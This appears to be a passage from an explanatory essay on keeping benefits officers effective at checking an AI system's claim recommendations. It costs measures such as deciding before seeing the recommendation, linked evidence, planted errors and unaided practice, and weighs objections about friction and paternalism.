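The new screen shows the file first. For all ten recommended refusals, the officer must record a provisional decision and a reason before seeing the recommendation. The office adds ten randomly chosen approvals to this group so that officers don't learn to assume a hidden recommendation is a refusal. When the recommendation appears, each reason given for it links to the relevant line in the file.

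| Change | Claims affected each day | Extra minutes each day |
|---|---|---|
| Officer decides before seeing the recommendation | 20 | 80 |
| Reasons link to the evidence | 38 | −19 |
| Officer investigates claims flagged as unusual | 4 | 20 |
| Officer decides claims without AI, then compares | 2 | 30 |
| Planted error, on average every second day | 0.5 | 5 |
| Weekly 20-minute discussion of disagreements | – | 4 |
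| Total | | 120 |

The changes take two hours a day, or an average of three minutes per claim. A team of ten officers would need three more people to handle the same number of claims. But at 13 minutes per claim, the office would still save 12 of the 15 minutes that the AI originally saved.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many mistakes it prevents. If the system gets 5% of claims wrong, the officer sees about two mistakes a day. If the new arrangement raises the share the officer corrects from 30% to 60%, that is an extra 0.6 corrections a day, each taking 200 minutes. That seems a good use of time if the mistake would have left a family without income for months, but a poor one if it would have caused a £5 overpayment. The office would also have to subtract any correct recommendations that officers wrongly overturned.

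If the trial showed no improvement, the office should drop the measures that did not help. It might keep the two unaided claims anyway, because they protect skills that a short trial would not measure.

### Friction, efficiency and paternalism

People may dislike having to think harder. In the meals experiment, those who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. But on average, people rated their wish to use the system frequently only slightly lower with a forcing design (3.62 out of 5) than with ordinary advice (3.78), a difference that could be due to chance. In interviews by Ghosh and colleagues, only one of 12 participants preferred no prompts, although one complained of "more mental work than I expected".

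Resistance could grow as people see the prompts again and again. Officers might type a meaningless reason just to reveal the recommendation, which would take time without protecting anyone. Forcing also seems to help some people more than others. On the full meals task, it significantly improved results where the AI was wrong only for participants who enjoyed demanding mental work. So it makes sense to reserve friction for important decisions and to watch for people who comply without thinking.

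Safeguards reduce the efficiency gain, but the caseworker example shows that they need not eliminate it. An office that ignores the effects of its mistakes will also overstate its savings, because claimants may spend months appealing. Some safeguards are a waste of money, however. If a system is much more accurate than its supervisors, the office may do better to automate routine decisions openly and use the freed time for appeals, while making sure that some officers stay practised at deciding cases.

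The most difficult objection is that compulsory work without AI may be paternalistic, because it is odd to defend people's autonomy by forbidding them to use a tool they have chosen. This objection is strong for private users. A company could offer a setting that gives hints before answers, which people could turn on when they want to learn, but adults should be free to leave it off. Schools have more reason to require work without AI, because children are still developing the skills they will need to choose for themselves.

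An employer can justify compulsory practice on different grounds, because benefits officers practise so that claimants have someone who can correct a mistake, just as pilots practise for the sake of their passengers. This does not justify making officers practise skills the job no longer requires, such as long division by hand, even if doing so might sharpen their minds.
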